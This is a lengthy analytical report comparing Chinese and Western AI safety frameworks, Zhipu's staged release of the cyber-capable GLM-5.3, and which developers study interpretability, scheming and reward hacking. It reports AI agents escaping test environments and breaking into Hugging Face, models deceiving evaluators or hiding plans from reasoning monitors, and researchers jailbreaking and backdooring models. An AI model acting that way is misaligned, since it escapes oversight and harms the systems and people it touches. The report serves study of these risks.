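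TC260 grades risk by how intelligent a system is, where people use it and how many use it, whereas a lab's capability threshold depends mostly on what a model could help someone do. TC260 might therefore rank a moderately capable system that runs a power grid above a more capable one in a research laboratory, while the labs would worry more about the second.

None of this binds companies directly, but Wen calls the framework a yardstick that regulators can hold up to companies, which gives companies a reason to follow it. Sheehan and Singer considered whether TC260 wrote it mainly for foreigners, since it issues an official English translation and calls for international cooperation. They concluded that the second edition was mostly for Chinese readers, partly because TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity week and not at the United Nations a week later. The third edition appeared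 shortly before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump, but Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released it at the opening of the same annual event, so the event's schedule is enough to explain the timing.

### Chinese tests and thresholds

CAICT, which organised the companies' pledge, also tests their models. It tested 15 in July 2025 and introduced a revised set of safety tests, Benchmark 2.0, in February 2026. One state institute therefore helps write the promises, collect the signatures and measure the results. Western developers have no close equivalent, because METR, which helped shape their frameworks, is not under a government ministry.

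A major state-affiliated think tank evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

The closest Chinese counterpart to the three labs' frameworks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, rather than a regulator, published in July 2025. They divide severe risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and harm to society as a whole, and ask developers to set a yellow line and a red line for each risk. The yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it means suspending deployment or development. The two lines work much like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and critical levels.

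The laboratory's first technical report applied these lines to seven areas:

| Area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
| Strategic deception | Most models below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
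| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models above the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | The laboratory could not rule out that most models were above the yellow line |
| Collusion between AI systems | No red line crossed |

No model crossed a red line in any area. A second report, in February 2026, used harder scenarios to examine five of the areas and left out biology and chemistry. The biological result resembles the three labs' reasoning when they apply safeguards because they cannot rule out a danger. However, when OpenAI or Anthropic reaches that conclusion about its own model, its policy requires it to act, whereas a yellow or red result from Shanghai does not oblige DeepSeek or Alibaba to act.

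### What "safety" covers

The Chinese word in all these titles, *anquan*, means both safety and security, and officials apply it to the state as well as to people. The Interim Measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of the state. Sheehan and Singer write that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they do not expect that to change.

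This is the main objection to Singer's view that Chinese and Western pledges converge. Two companies may both promise "safety" when one means bioweapons and the other means questions about Tiananmen Square. In the third edition of its framework, TC260 lists illegal output as a consequence of bad training data and of attacks on a model's safeguards. It also lists, among the security risks inherent in AI, foreign export controls that cut off chips and software. OhmyNews finds further items that American lists lack, including threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes a country's right not to take sides.

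"Controllable" is ambiguous too. In Chinese technology policy it has long meant both independent of foreign suppliers and under human command. When a senior official repeated the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" in a 2025 essay, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* interpreted it as a sign of concern about losing control of AI. That may be right, but the slogan alone is not enough evidence. Sheehan and Singer suggest a link between the two meanings, since an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control.

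The agreement on severe risks holds despite the objection, because TC260's descriptions of AI resisting shutdown and deceiving evaluators are too specific to be about censorship, and a long list can include both concerns. But the objection does raise doubts about how much weight the severe risks carry. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in the second edition and could not tell how the party ranks them. The think tank that tested the coding models did rank them in its own report, and made loss of control by human-level AI a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised".

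Chinese developers' safety priorities depend largely on what officials enforce. A company can lose its permission to operate if its chatbot gives a forbidden answer, while neglecting the risk of self-replication has so far brought no comparable penalty. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to produce politically acceptable answers, which is the kind of safety work these incentives reward.

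Agreement on the dangers has also not led to agreement on how to address them. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI spoke in favour of moderating the pace of development. CNA reported that the state newspaper China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

### Borrowed or home-grown

The companies' 2024 pledge shows the clearest foreign influence, because it shares some wording with the Seoul text. In the same month, CAICT published *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on governing AI risks, and wrote that it had drawn widely on international initiatives, other economies' efforts and industry practice.

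TC260's 2024 scenario also looks partly borrowed. Like METR's idea of autonomous replication, it includes resource acquisition and self-copying, but it adds self-awareness. The phrase "loss of control" seems to have come into use in China before anyone there had settled what it meant. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing.

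These ideas spread partly through scientists. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the history of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin founded with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants signed a statement that named self-replication, power-seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception as red lines. TC260's scenario, which includes self-replication and power-seeking, followed six months later. The Chinese founders helped write those red lines, so it is not quite accurate to call their source "Western".

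Chinese safety priorities also had domestic origins. In a January 2026 report, CAICT traces its work to its own 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI and a 2022 AI safety framework, both older than Anthropic's first policy. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative called for safer, more reliable and more controllable AI in October 2023. These texts show that Chinese institutions were already thinking about risk and control. They are weaker evidence that those institutions independently feared AI would seek power, because "controllable" can mean many other things.

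By 2026, events had become a more important source of safety priorities than texts. TC260 attributes its examples of misbehaving models to industry reports. Its description of a model that breaks into real systems to get a better test score fits what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face two months earlier. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, warned about the same behaviour on 1 September, according to The Standard. In a related case in August, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British test environment. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan attributes officials' growing concern largely to the technology itself, and also to groups inside China that raised the subject with the leadership. He adds that the government has not decided what it thinks.

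The early vocabulary was mostly borrowed, while the later detail was based more on what AI agents, mainly American ones, had done. The focus on political and trade risks originated in China.

Given this history, DeepSeek and Alibaba are less independent than their absence from Seoul suggests. Both signed a pledge in December 2024 that repeated much of the Seoul text, and Alibaba helped write TC260's second edition. Any red-teaming at either company since then could simply be the result of following the pledge. But neither document includes setting a capability threshold or holding back a model that exceeds one, so a Chinese developer that did either would have gone beyond both documents.

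## Safety tests and release decisions at Zhipu, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This delay went beyond both the Chinese companies' pledge and TC260's framework. Because a delay may lose a company customers, the decision could be better evidence of Zhipu's priorities than a framework would be.

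### Zhipu's test results

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released two months earlier. In the GLM-5.3 model card, the company attributes every improvement to post-training, the training done after a model has learned to predict text. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Zhipu applied GLM-5.2's training recipe to a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, including some that resemble long software projects.

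As Zhipu extended this training, it writes, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Its card gives these results:

| Test | What the figure is | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known flaws found, % | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench | Average score for building attacks | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
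| ExploitGym, two hours | Tasks solved | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Tasks solved | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

(*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes Anthropic's scores on the first two tests to Mythos 5 instead of Fable 5.)

GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym is weak evidence that it outperforms Fable 5, the model it beat. Its lead is 0.7 percentage points, or about 11 of the 1,507 tasks. Zhipu ran the test only once, and a single run with that many tasks has a statistical error of about 0.9 points.

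In two hours, GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as its predecessor, an improvement in exploitation far too large to be chance. This is the more worrying result, because an attacker has to turn a flaw into a working attack, while a defender can start repairing it as soon as someone finds it. GLM-5.3 remained well behind the best American models at exploitation. The Italian IT company noze (2026), in *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, points out that Zhipu did not itself run the American models on ExploitGym, so their scores may not be strictly comparable.

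Zhipu's card describes the model's cyber skill as "emergent", but the skill was partly intended. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Zhipu had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu wanted a model that could discover flaws and did not expect the model's ability to exploit them to improve so much as well. The result supports the argument that related skills develop together, though it would be stronger evidence if Zhipu had trained the model only to write ordinary software.

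### The two weeks before the weights

Interconnects quotes Zhipu's plan for a "staged approach to release". Selected security partners would evaluate GLM-5.3 first, wider access would follow, and Zhipu would publish the weights "once the necessary safety evaluations and release preparations are complete". On its own service, Zhipu would use a classifier to check users' requests and would monitor the model's written reasoning.

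Zhipu also did some work for defenders. On the day of the announcement, it opened a website listing more than 2,400 flaws that it claims its models have found, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects. It offered to use a GLM model to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

Zhipu planned to release the weights when the safety work was complete, and expected to do so in two weeks. In the passage that Interconnects quotes, Zhipu names no threshold or test result that would have delayed the release further.

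The delay also applied only to the weights. Subscribers to Zhipu's coding plan, which starts at $18 a month, could use GLM-5.3 from the first day. Zhipu had a good reason to treat the two kinds of access differently, since it can still block a subscriber who asks for help with an attack. But subscribers could already use the model while the security partners were looking for problems.

Zhipu did release the weights. noze dates the release to 25 August, three days earlier than planned, while the German site KIberblick (2026) dates it to 28 August. KIberblick also reports that Zhipu had said it wanted to harden the model first.

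The model card doesn't show what that hardening achieved. It gives the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores that Zhipu announced at launch, so either the model's cyber ability did not change or Zhipu did not repeat the tests. The safeguards could still have improved, because a model can keep a skill and refuse more often to use it. But the card gives no refusal rate, no findings from the security partners, and no tests for biological weapons or loss of control. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers later got past the model's safeguards in most attempts, using simple techniques.

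Zhipu's release of a smaller model makes the delay look even less protective. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has less than half as many parameters as the main model, before those of the main model. By 2 September, according to noze, people had downloaded Flash more than 441,000 times and the main model about 94,000 times. Unless Flash is much worse at cyberattacks, Zhipu held back the larger model while releasing a similarly dangerous one that more people could run.

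One restriction in the main model's licence remained after the delay ended. A company that sells access to hosted models, and whose group has more than $10 billion in annual revenue, must pass a security review by Zhipu before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Zhipu decides what the review involves. These hosts serve many people, so a review could improve the safeguards that most users encounter. It would not stop a criminal from downloading and misusing the weights, and it gives Zhipu some control over its largest potential competitors in selling the model.

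### Doubts about the delay

Most published criticism was about the effect of the delay rather than Zhipu's sincerity. Interconnects credited the company with doing "some of the right things" but thought that such safeguards barely matter once the weights are public. Zhipu acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model. On 17 August, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement and warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Zhipu, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

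Zhipu also had commercial reasons for the delay. While it withheld the weights, no other company could host GLM-5.3, so users had to go through Zhipu. The warning also advertised the model's strength, and Interconnects thinks benchmark results directly affect the company's share price. However, Interconnects also thinks speed is probably the main reason Chinese developers keep up. It estimates that Zhipu releases a model days after finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Two weeks is a noticeable delay for a company that competes on speed, although Zhipu limited the harm to its business by selling subscriptions in the meantime.

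Some evidence supports Zhipu's defence of open weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July breach because safeguards on leading American models prevented them from helping. This supports Mistral's complaint that closed models may refuse to help defenders. Anthropic's researchers also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems. That is a reason to publish the weights eventually, but waiting first would give defenders a head start. Two weeks is a short head start because maintainers have to fix each flaw and then wait for users to install the fix.

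### Other Chinese developers with similar models

If a model's abilities determine how its developer behaves, companies with similar test scores should take similar precautions. Zhipu's card lists a CyberGym score of 83.3% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, almost as high as GLM-5.3's, so DeepSeek had nearly as much reason as Zhipu to worry about a model that finds flaws. The card has no ExploitGym score for V4 Pro, and that score matters more because exploitation was what surprised Zhipu.

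Moonshot and Alibaba had less reason to worry than Zhipu. Within two hours, Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 36 ExploitGym tasks and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max solved 14, compared with 105 for Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 could not complete the most serious kind of attack on any ExploitBench task. If either company published such a model without a delay, that would be consistent with the view that the risks themselves produce the agreement.

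The gap between these models may be smaller than it looks. Zhipu calculated the "two hours" from each model's usual speed of producing text, 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, rather than measuring clock time. If each model had two hours at its own speed, GLM-5.3 could write nearly three times as much as Kimi K3. noze reads the same footnote differently and thinks the method gave the models equal amounts of text.

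Test scores also don't measure how much a company spends on safety. A reader commenting on the Interconnects article suggests that Zhipu and Alibaba have the best safety teams in China, but adds that every Chinese developer is short of computing power and that safety tests of complicated agents need a lot of it. This is only one reader's impression, but if it is right about computing power, a developer might agree with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about a danger and still test for it less.

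### Reward hacking

Chinese developers have published more about stopping their models from cheating. Zhipu needed more practice tasks for GLM-5.3 than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some of them. A separate agent graded the model's work. To make the grading reliable, Zhipu built the grader without showing it the reference solution, and counted its verdict only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected a task left untouched or unfinished.

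This check works best against crude shortcuts. A grader that rejects an unfinished program may still accept one that copies its answers.

Zhipu took similar precautions when it tested the finished model. In its cyber tests, agents could reach only a few approved internet addresses, such as the one for downloading Python packages. For CyberGym, it also removed each project's version history, where an agent might have found the fix. In another benchmark, the original checks searched for suspicious patterns in the code and flagged honest work, so Zhipu had an AI agent inspect the solutions instead. The escape of OpenAI's agents from the ExploitGym test in July shows why such precautions matter.

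DeepSeek's scoring of R1 and Alibaba's ROME paper dealt with related problems, and all this work came well after *Concrete Problems*. None of the three companies needed that paper to give them a reason to care about reward hacking, because a coding model that fakes its results is a worse product. Their attention to it is therefore good evidence that similar training causes similar faults, but much weaker evidence that they share the concern about severe risks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

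### ByteDance's data and safety department

ByteDance has formed a top-level department for AI data and safety, according to TechNode, which cites the Chinese site IT Home. The department has the same standing as Seed, which develops ByteDance's models, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The word "safety" can be misleading here, as the department's head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

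The department reportedly grew out of a global data team from 2023. It finds, generates and cleans training data, sets standards for it and evaluates its quality. Such work can make a model safer, for example by removing instructions for making weapons, but the reported duties do not include evaluating dangerous capabilities. ByteDance formed the department after OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group, but does not seem to have copied it. Wang's background suggests that "safety" here may refer more to what appears on a platform than to what a model could help someone do.

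### Convergence or imitation

The best argument for treating Zhipu's decision to withhold GLM-5.3's weights as independent convergence is that the company had made the opposite decision two months before. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models. CAISI found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from February, and that its safeguards allowed it to help agents develop attacks. Zhipu then trained the same base model further to produce GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high on exploitation tests. The company's founders and base model had not changed, so the new test results are a natural explanation for the different decision.

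But any of several events outside the company could have made Zhipu more cautious, even if GLM-5.3 had scored no better than GLM-5.2. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) presented GLM-5.2 as a gain for hackers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Zhipu's model helped with the investigation. By August, the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models.

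Anthropic had also shown publicly how to release such a model. In the spring it limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar. Several months later, Zhipu gave selected security partners much the same role. The passage that Interconnects quotes does not credit Anthropic or anyone else, but Zhipu was clearly following Anthropic's work closely, since it compared its model with Anthropic's and ran its tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

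Simple imitation does not explain why Zhipu's restriction was temporary. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks, and have announced no end date for this requirement. A company that intends to publish its weights cannot require registration permanently, so giving defenders a head start is one of the few precautions it can take. Mistral, which also publishes weights, chose a similar delay for Large 4 that October. Zhipu and Mistral may have chosen the same method because they have the same business model, or Mistral may have followed Zhipu.

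Zhipu may have followed an existing template when it staged GLM-5.3's release, but this is a weaker explanation. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and the Shanghai framework recommends a controlled release once a model crosses a yellow line. GLM-5.3's staged release resembles that advice, but Zhipu did not treat GLM-5.2 the same way, even though both documents already existed in June.

Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested in June that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not respond to Axios, and nobody has proved the claim. Even if it is true, the large improvement came later, between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Interconnects argues that a developer cannot simply distil the practice environments behind that kind of improvement, or the systems that run them. Zhipu would also still have had to decide for itself whether to publish the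 weights of a model with copied abilities.

Zhipu probably found the danger in its own model and borrowed at least part of its response. GLM-5.3 is the best example so far of a Chinese developer changing a release because of its own test results, but it is weak evidence of independent judgement, because by August 2026 every serious developer knew that Anthropic had restricted a model over the same ability. Alibaba's ROME paper is better evidence that a developer can come across a danger independently, though Alibaba did not hold back a product as a result.

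Zhipu's internal records could change this assessment. If the company had planned to publish the weights on 14 August and dropped that plan after seeing the exploitation scores, the risk would be the main cause of the delay. If it began planning a staged release in the spring, after Anthropic's announcement and before GLM-5.3 had any scores, imitation would be a more likely cause. The security partners' reports would show whether Zhipu changed anything in response to their findings. A rule written before the release that stated which results would extend the delay would be evidence that Zhipu was prepared to miss its own release date.

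Outsiders may learn more from Zhipu's later models. If Zhipu delays its next model when nobody in Washington is talking about open weights, fear of regulation will look like a poor explanation for the first delay. Holding back a model over a danger that no American lab had yet made public would be stronger evidence of independent judgement.

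## Whether the developers study the same problems

The research topics a developer chooses are better evidence of what its staff consider important than its safety frameworks or release delays. A developer can write a framework to satisfy a regulator, or delay a release partly for commercial reasons. Research is harder to explain in those ways, because no law requires a company to find out how a model represents a lie, and the company has to pay the researchers and give them computing power it could have used for products.

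If the agreement was inherited, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should be funding topics that other developers neglect, including some that bring in no money. If it comes from the risks themselves, developers with similar models should be studying similar faults. If it comes from law, research should be concentrated on what companies must demonstrate to regulators.

### What the three labs published up to 2024

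Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents that the three labs had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the labs' websites and wrote a program to find preprints (papers posted online before peer review) with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the labs. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best. They also considered how each kind of work could help a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

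| Research approach | Papers | What a company gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Better training from human feedback | 31 | More helpful and less offensive chatbots |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Mostly indirect: easier hiring, and insights that may improve later models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Use in settings where failures are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence to show regulators |
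| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Little, and the work may limit what agents can do |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable answers, for example in health care |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little in the near future |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | Help in complying with privacy law |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Little, and the findings may create legal risk |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. Commercial value easily explains the work on human feedback, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that people want to use. It explains the work on interpretability less well, because most customers never see it. Interpretability was a shared priority, but Anthropic did most of the work on it up to 2024 and wrote 12 of the papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's own values and history may be the reason.

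The counts leave out unpublished research, and this probably affects some topics more than others. Companies have much more reason to keep robustness research private than interpretability research, because a paper on resisting attacks can teach attackers how to get around the defence.

The categories also came partly from the AI safety community. Delaney and colleagues took them from earlier research agendas, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a list by Open Philanthropy. Their study can therefore show how the labs divided their effort among the community's topics, but it would probably miss a danger that none of the agendas listed.

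### Papers from nine developers since 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) extends the comparison to six outside developers. It starts from a collection of papers that Zach Stein-Perlman compiled for AI Lab Watch, the blog that criticised xAI's framework. The institute added papers up to the end of May 2026 and searched for work by xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. It counts papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from a misaligned model, but excludes model cards, capabilities research and papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up).

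| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Zhipu | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three labs wrote 114 of the 127 papers, or 90%. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the zeros. If a company's papers appeared at random at Alibaba's average rate, it would have none over the whole period only about 2% of the time. (The figure is somewhat higher for xAI and Mistral, which only started in 2023.)

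However, the institute's rule favours the kinds of research that the three labs do. A study of how often a chatbot gives politically forbidden answers would not count, although a Chinese regulator would call it safety research. The rule also counts a short paper the same as a large team's year-long project.

Meta evidently did some of this research without its recruits from the three labs. It published five papers in 2024, when Yann LeCun was still its chief AI scientist and most of the recruits worked elsewhere. It published one in 2025 and three in the first five months of 2026, after the recruits had arrived. The recent increase fits the view that the recruits brought this research with them, but the numbers are too small to show a trend.

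### The topics compared

The next table combines the index with the developers' own frameworks, safety reports, products and survey answers. The marks mean the following:

- Strong: the company has a team that works on the topic and has published several pieces of work on it.
- Some: it has at least one paper, test, tool, safeguard or team.
- None found: the index counts no papers from the company, and the other documents compared here describe no such work. The company may still do it privately.
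- Unclear: the index counts papers from the company, but its table gives their years and not their topics.

| Topic | The three labs | Meta | xAI | Mistral | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Strong | Unclear | None found | None found | None found | None found | Unclear |
| Oversight of stronger models | Strong | Unclear | None found | None found | None found | None found | Unclear |
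| Deception and scheming | Strong | Some | None found | None found | Some | None found | Unclear |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Strong | Some | None found | None found | Some | None found | Unclear |
| Honesty | Strong | Some | Some | None found | None found | None found | Unclear |
| Reward hacking | Strong | Unclear | None found | None found | Some | Some | Some |
| Robustness to misuse | Strong | Strong | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
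| Content safety | Strong | Some | None found | Some | Some | Some | Strong |

All the developers do some work on misuse, and nearly all work on content safety (keeping illegal or offensive material out of a model's answers). Meta, Alibaba and Mistral have each released models that screen text for harmful content, and DeepSeek reported safety tests of R1 in its 2025 paper in *Nature*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ most clearly from the others on the topics at the top of the table.

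The three labs agree that interpretability matters but not on how to study it. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of having tools by 2027 that could "reliably detect most model problems". That December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving up its attempt to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It turned to what it called pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers choose a practical task, such as drawing out a goal that a model has been trained to hide, and judge methods by how well they do it. The team cited the mixed results of earlier work as one reason for the change.

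**Deception and scheming.** Researchers often study deception using "model organisms", small models that they deliberately train to have a fault. One study found that models trained to deceive generally kept deceiving after standard safety training. Delaney and colleagues expected this field to grow slowly without outside funding, because the research does little for a company's reputation with customers, and a company that knows about a danger in its product may be easier to sue.

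The labs have supported the work, though this would not be expected from commercial interest alone. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic pays fellows to study model organisms, and OpenAI lists a team for "faithfulness and anti-scheming". Meta's closest equivalent is its analysis of whether Muse Spark recognised tests and behaved differently in them. Zhipu told the institute that its risk management for models used inside the company covers scheming, and that it checks whether those models take unexpected actions. It chose both answers from a prepared list, so they give little idea of what the work involves.

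**Monitoring a model's written reasoning** fails if training teaches the model to make that reasoning look innocent. For example, if a scorer marks a model down whenever it writes that it plans to cheat, the model may stop writing down the plan but keep cheating. OpenAI told the institute that it had found limited cases of such scoring, used by accident, in the training of some released models. OpenAI corrected the scoring and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor.

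Zhipu and OpenAI both endorsed the principle that developers should be careful about training of this kind. Their answers contain an identical sentence, which the institute's questionnaire probably supplied. If so, the shared wording isn't evidence that one company copied the other, and ticking a prepared statement takes little effort. Zhipu's monitoring of GLM-5.3's reasoning on its own service is better evidence that it takes the method seriously.

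Reading a model's reasoning can serve different priorities. OpenAI does it to find out whether the model intends to cheat. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how the state institute CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group instead checked R1's written reasoning for sensitive content. They put the rate of such content at 6% and treated it as a new risk to content security.

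**Honesty.** xAI and Meta both test honesty with the MASK benchmark. They have a commercial reason to do so, since customers need to trust what an assistant tells them. Law has had less influence than it might have. Delaney and colleagues note that China's 2023 draft rules required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", but the final version dropped this requirement, probably because no current system could comply.

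**Robustness to misuse.** Interest in unlearning, which removes specific knowledge from a trained model, grew because the EU's data protection law lets people demand that companies erase information about them. Researchers then adapted it to remove knowledge about weapons. One method, from the paper that introduced WMDP, finds the patterns inside a model that represent a dangerous subject and disrupts them, while leaving related harmless knowledge alone. Delaney and colleagues report that this reduced a model's score on questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity almost to the level of guessing, with little loss elsewhere.

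ByteDance began studying unlearning early. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports that the Center for AI Safety listed a paper on it by ByteDance's Responsible AI team among the best safety papers of 2023. The team also studied watermarking, which marks a model's text so that others can recognise its origin. WeChat AI, part of the Chinese company Tencent, worked with Peking University on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The researchers planted them in AI agents that shop online or use other software tools, with considerable success.

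### Research at Chinese universities and state laboratories

Universities do most of China's published safety research, so these companies are exceptions. For *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia collected papers on the safety of frontier models with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It found nearly 15 a month in the six months to May 2024, up from six a month in the seven months before. It treated the last two or three names on each paper as the senior researchers, and identified 11 groups with at least one person who had guided three or more papers.

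Most of the 11 groups were at universities. ByteDance had one, but Concordia left that group off its map of China because researchers in the United States had done the relevant work. The best-known safety research by a Chinese developer in this period is therefore weak evidence about whether people in China had reached the same concerns independently.

Universities and laboratories in China studied many of the problems that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic work on. A benchmark from Tianjin University tested models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote one benchmark with questions about biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation, and another that combined standard tests of harmlessness with Chinese values such as harmony. At Peking University, Yang Yaodong worked on "weak-to-strong correction", in which a weaker model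 helps to correct a stronger one. OpenAI had published experiments in 2023 with a weaker model supervising a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing tried to improve on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles.

The names of these methods suggest that many of the questions came from the three labs' papers. This is normal in science and is not a criticism of the Chinese work, but it means Yang's choice of problem cannot count as an independent discovery.

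Interpretability was the main gap. Concordia AI found little of it in 2024, partly because it counted only research on frontier models, and many interpretability researchers use smaller ones. The gap has since narrowed. In April 2025, Concordia listed Chinese papers on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for controlling AI systems more capable than people. Later that year it listed others on deception, unlearning, and AI agents that replicate themselves. Its 2026 newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* includes work on mechanistic interpretability.

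One example of this research is PACEbench, a test of hacking ability from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its creators thought existing tests were too easy and artificial, so they built networks of several computers, did not tell the model which of them had a flaw, and added real defences such as firewalls. According to Concordia AI, the seven models tested could exploit some single flaws but did much worse on the larger networks, and none got past the defences. The researchers concluded in late 2025 that current models were not yet a serious threat, but that conclusion was out of date by the following summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

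State institutes also test the companies' models. CAICT's 2025 study of 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of outputs, the code could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to bypass their safeguards. CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium-risk and the other four lower.

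These results come from people outside the companies, so they cannot show that Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu shares CAICT's concern. A university can study a model once its weights are public, but it cannot observe the model's training or change how the company trains the next one. Zhipu is the hardest to classify because it grew out of Tsinghua University, home to two of Concordia's 11 groups, and research that helps Zhipu may appear under the university's name. The institute's zero for Zhipu may therefore understate the research available to the company. Zhipu may also see less need for its own research team with those groups nearby.

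In November 2025, CAICT compared Chinese and foreign tests and found that their methods overlap but their subjects differ. Foreign tests concentrate on severe risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether a model complies with the country's laws, policies and values. The difference may be shrinking. Concordia's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT has since added deception and loss of control to its own benchmark.

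### Money, secrecy and commercial value

The three labs may also publish so much more because their safety teams are probably much larger. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff, who work on "immediate product safety", such as blocking attempts to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI listed eight areas of safety research, including interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations, but gave no staff numbers. A team the size of Zhipu's that has to protect a public product may have no time to study deception in small models.

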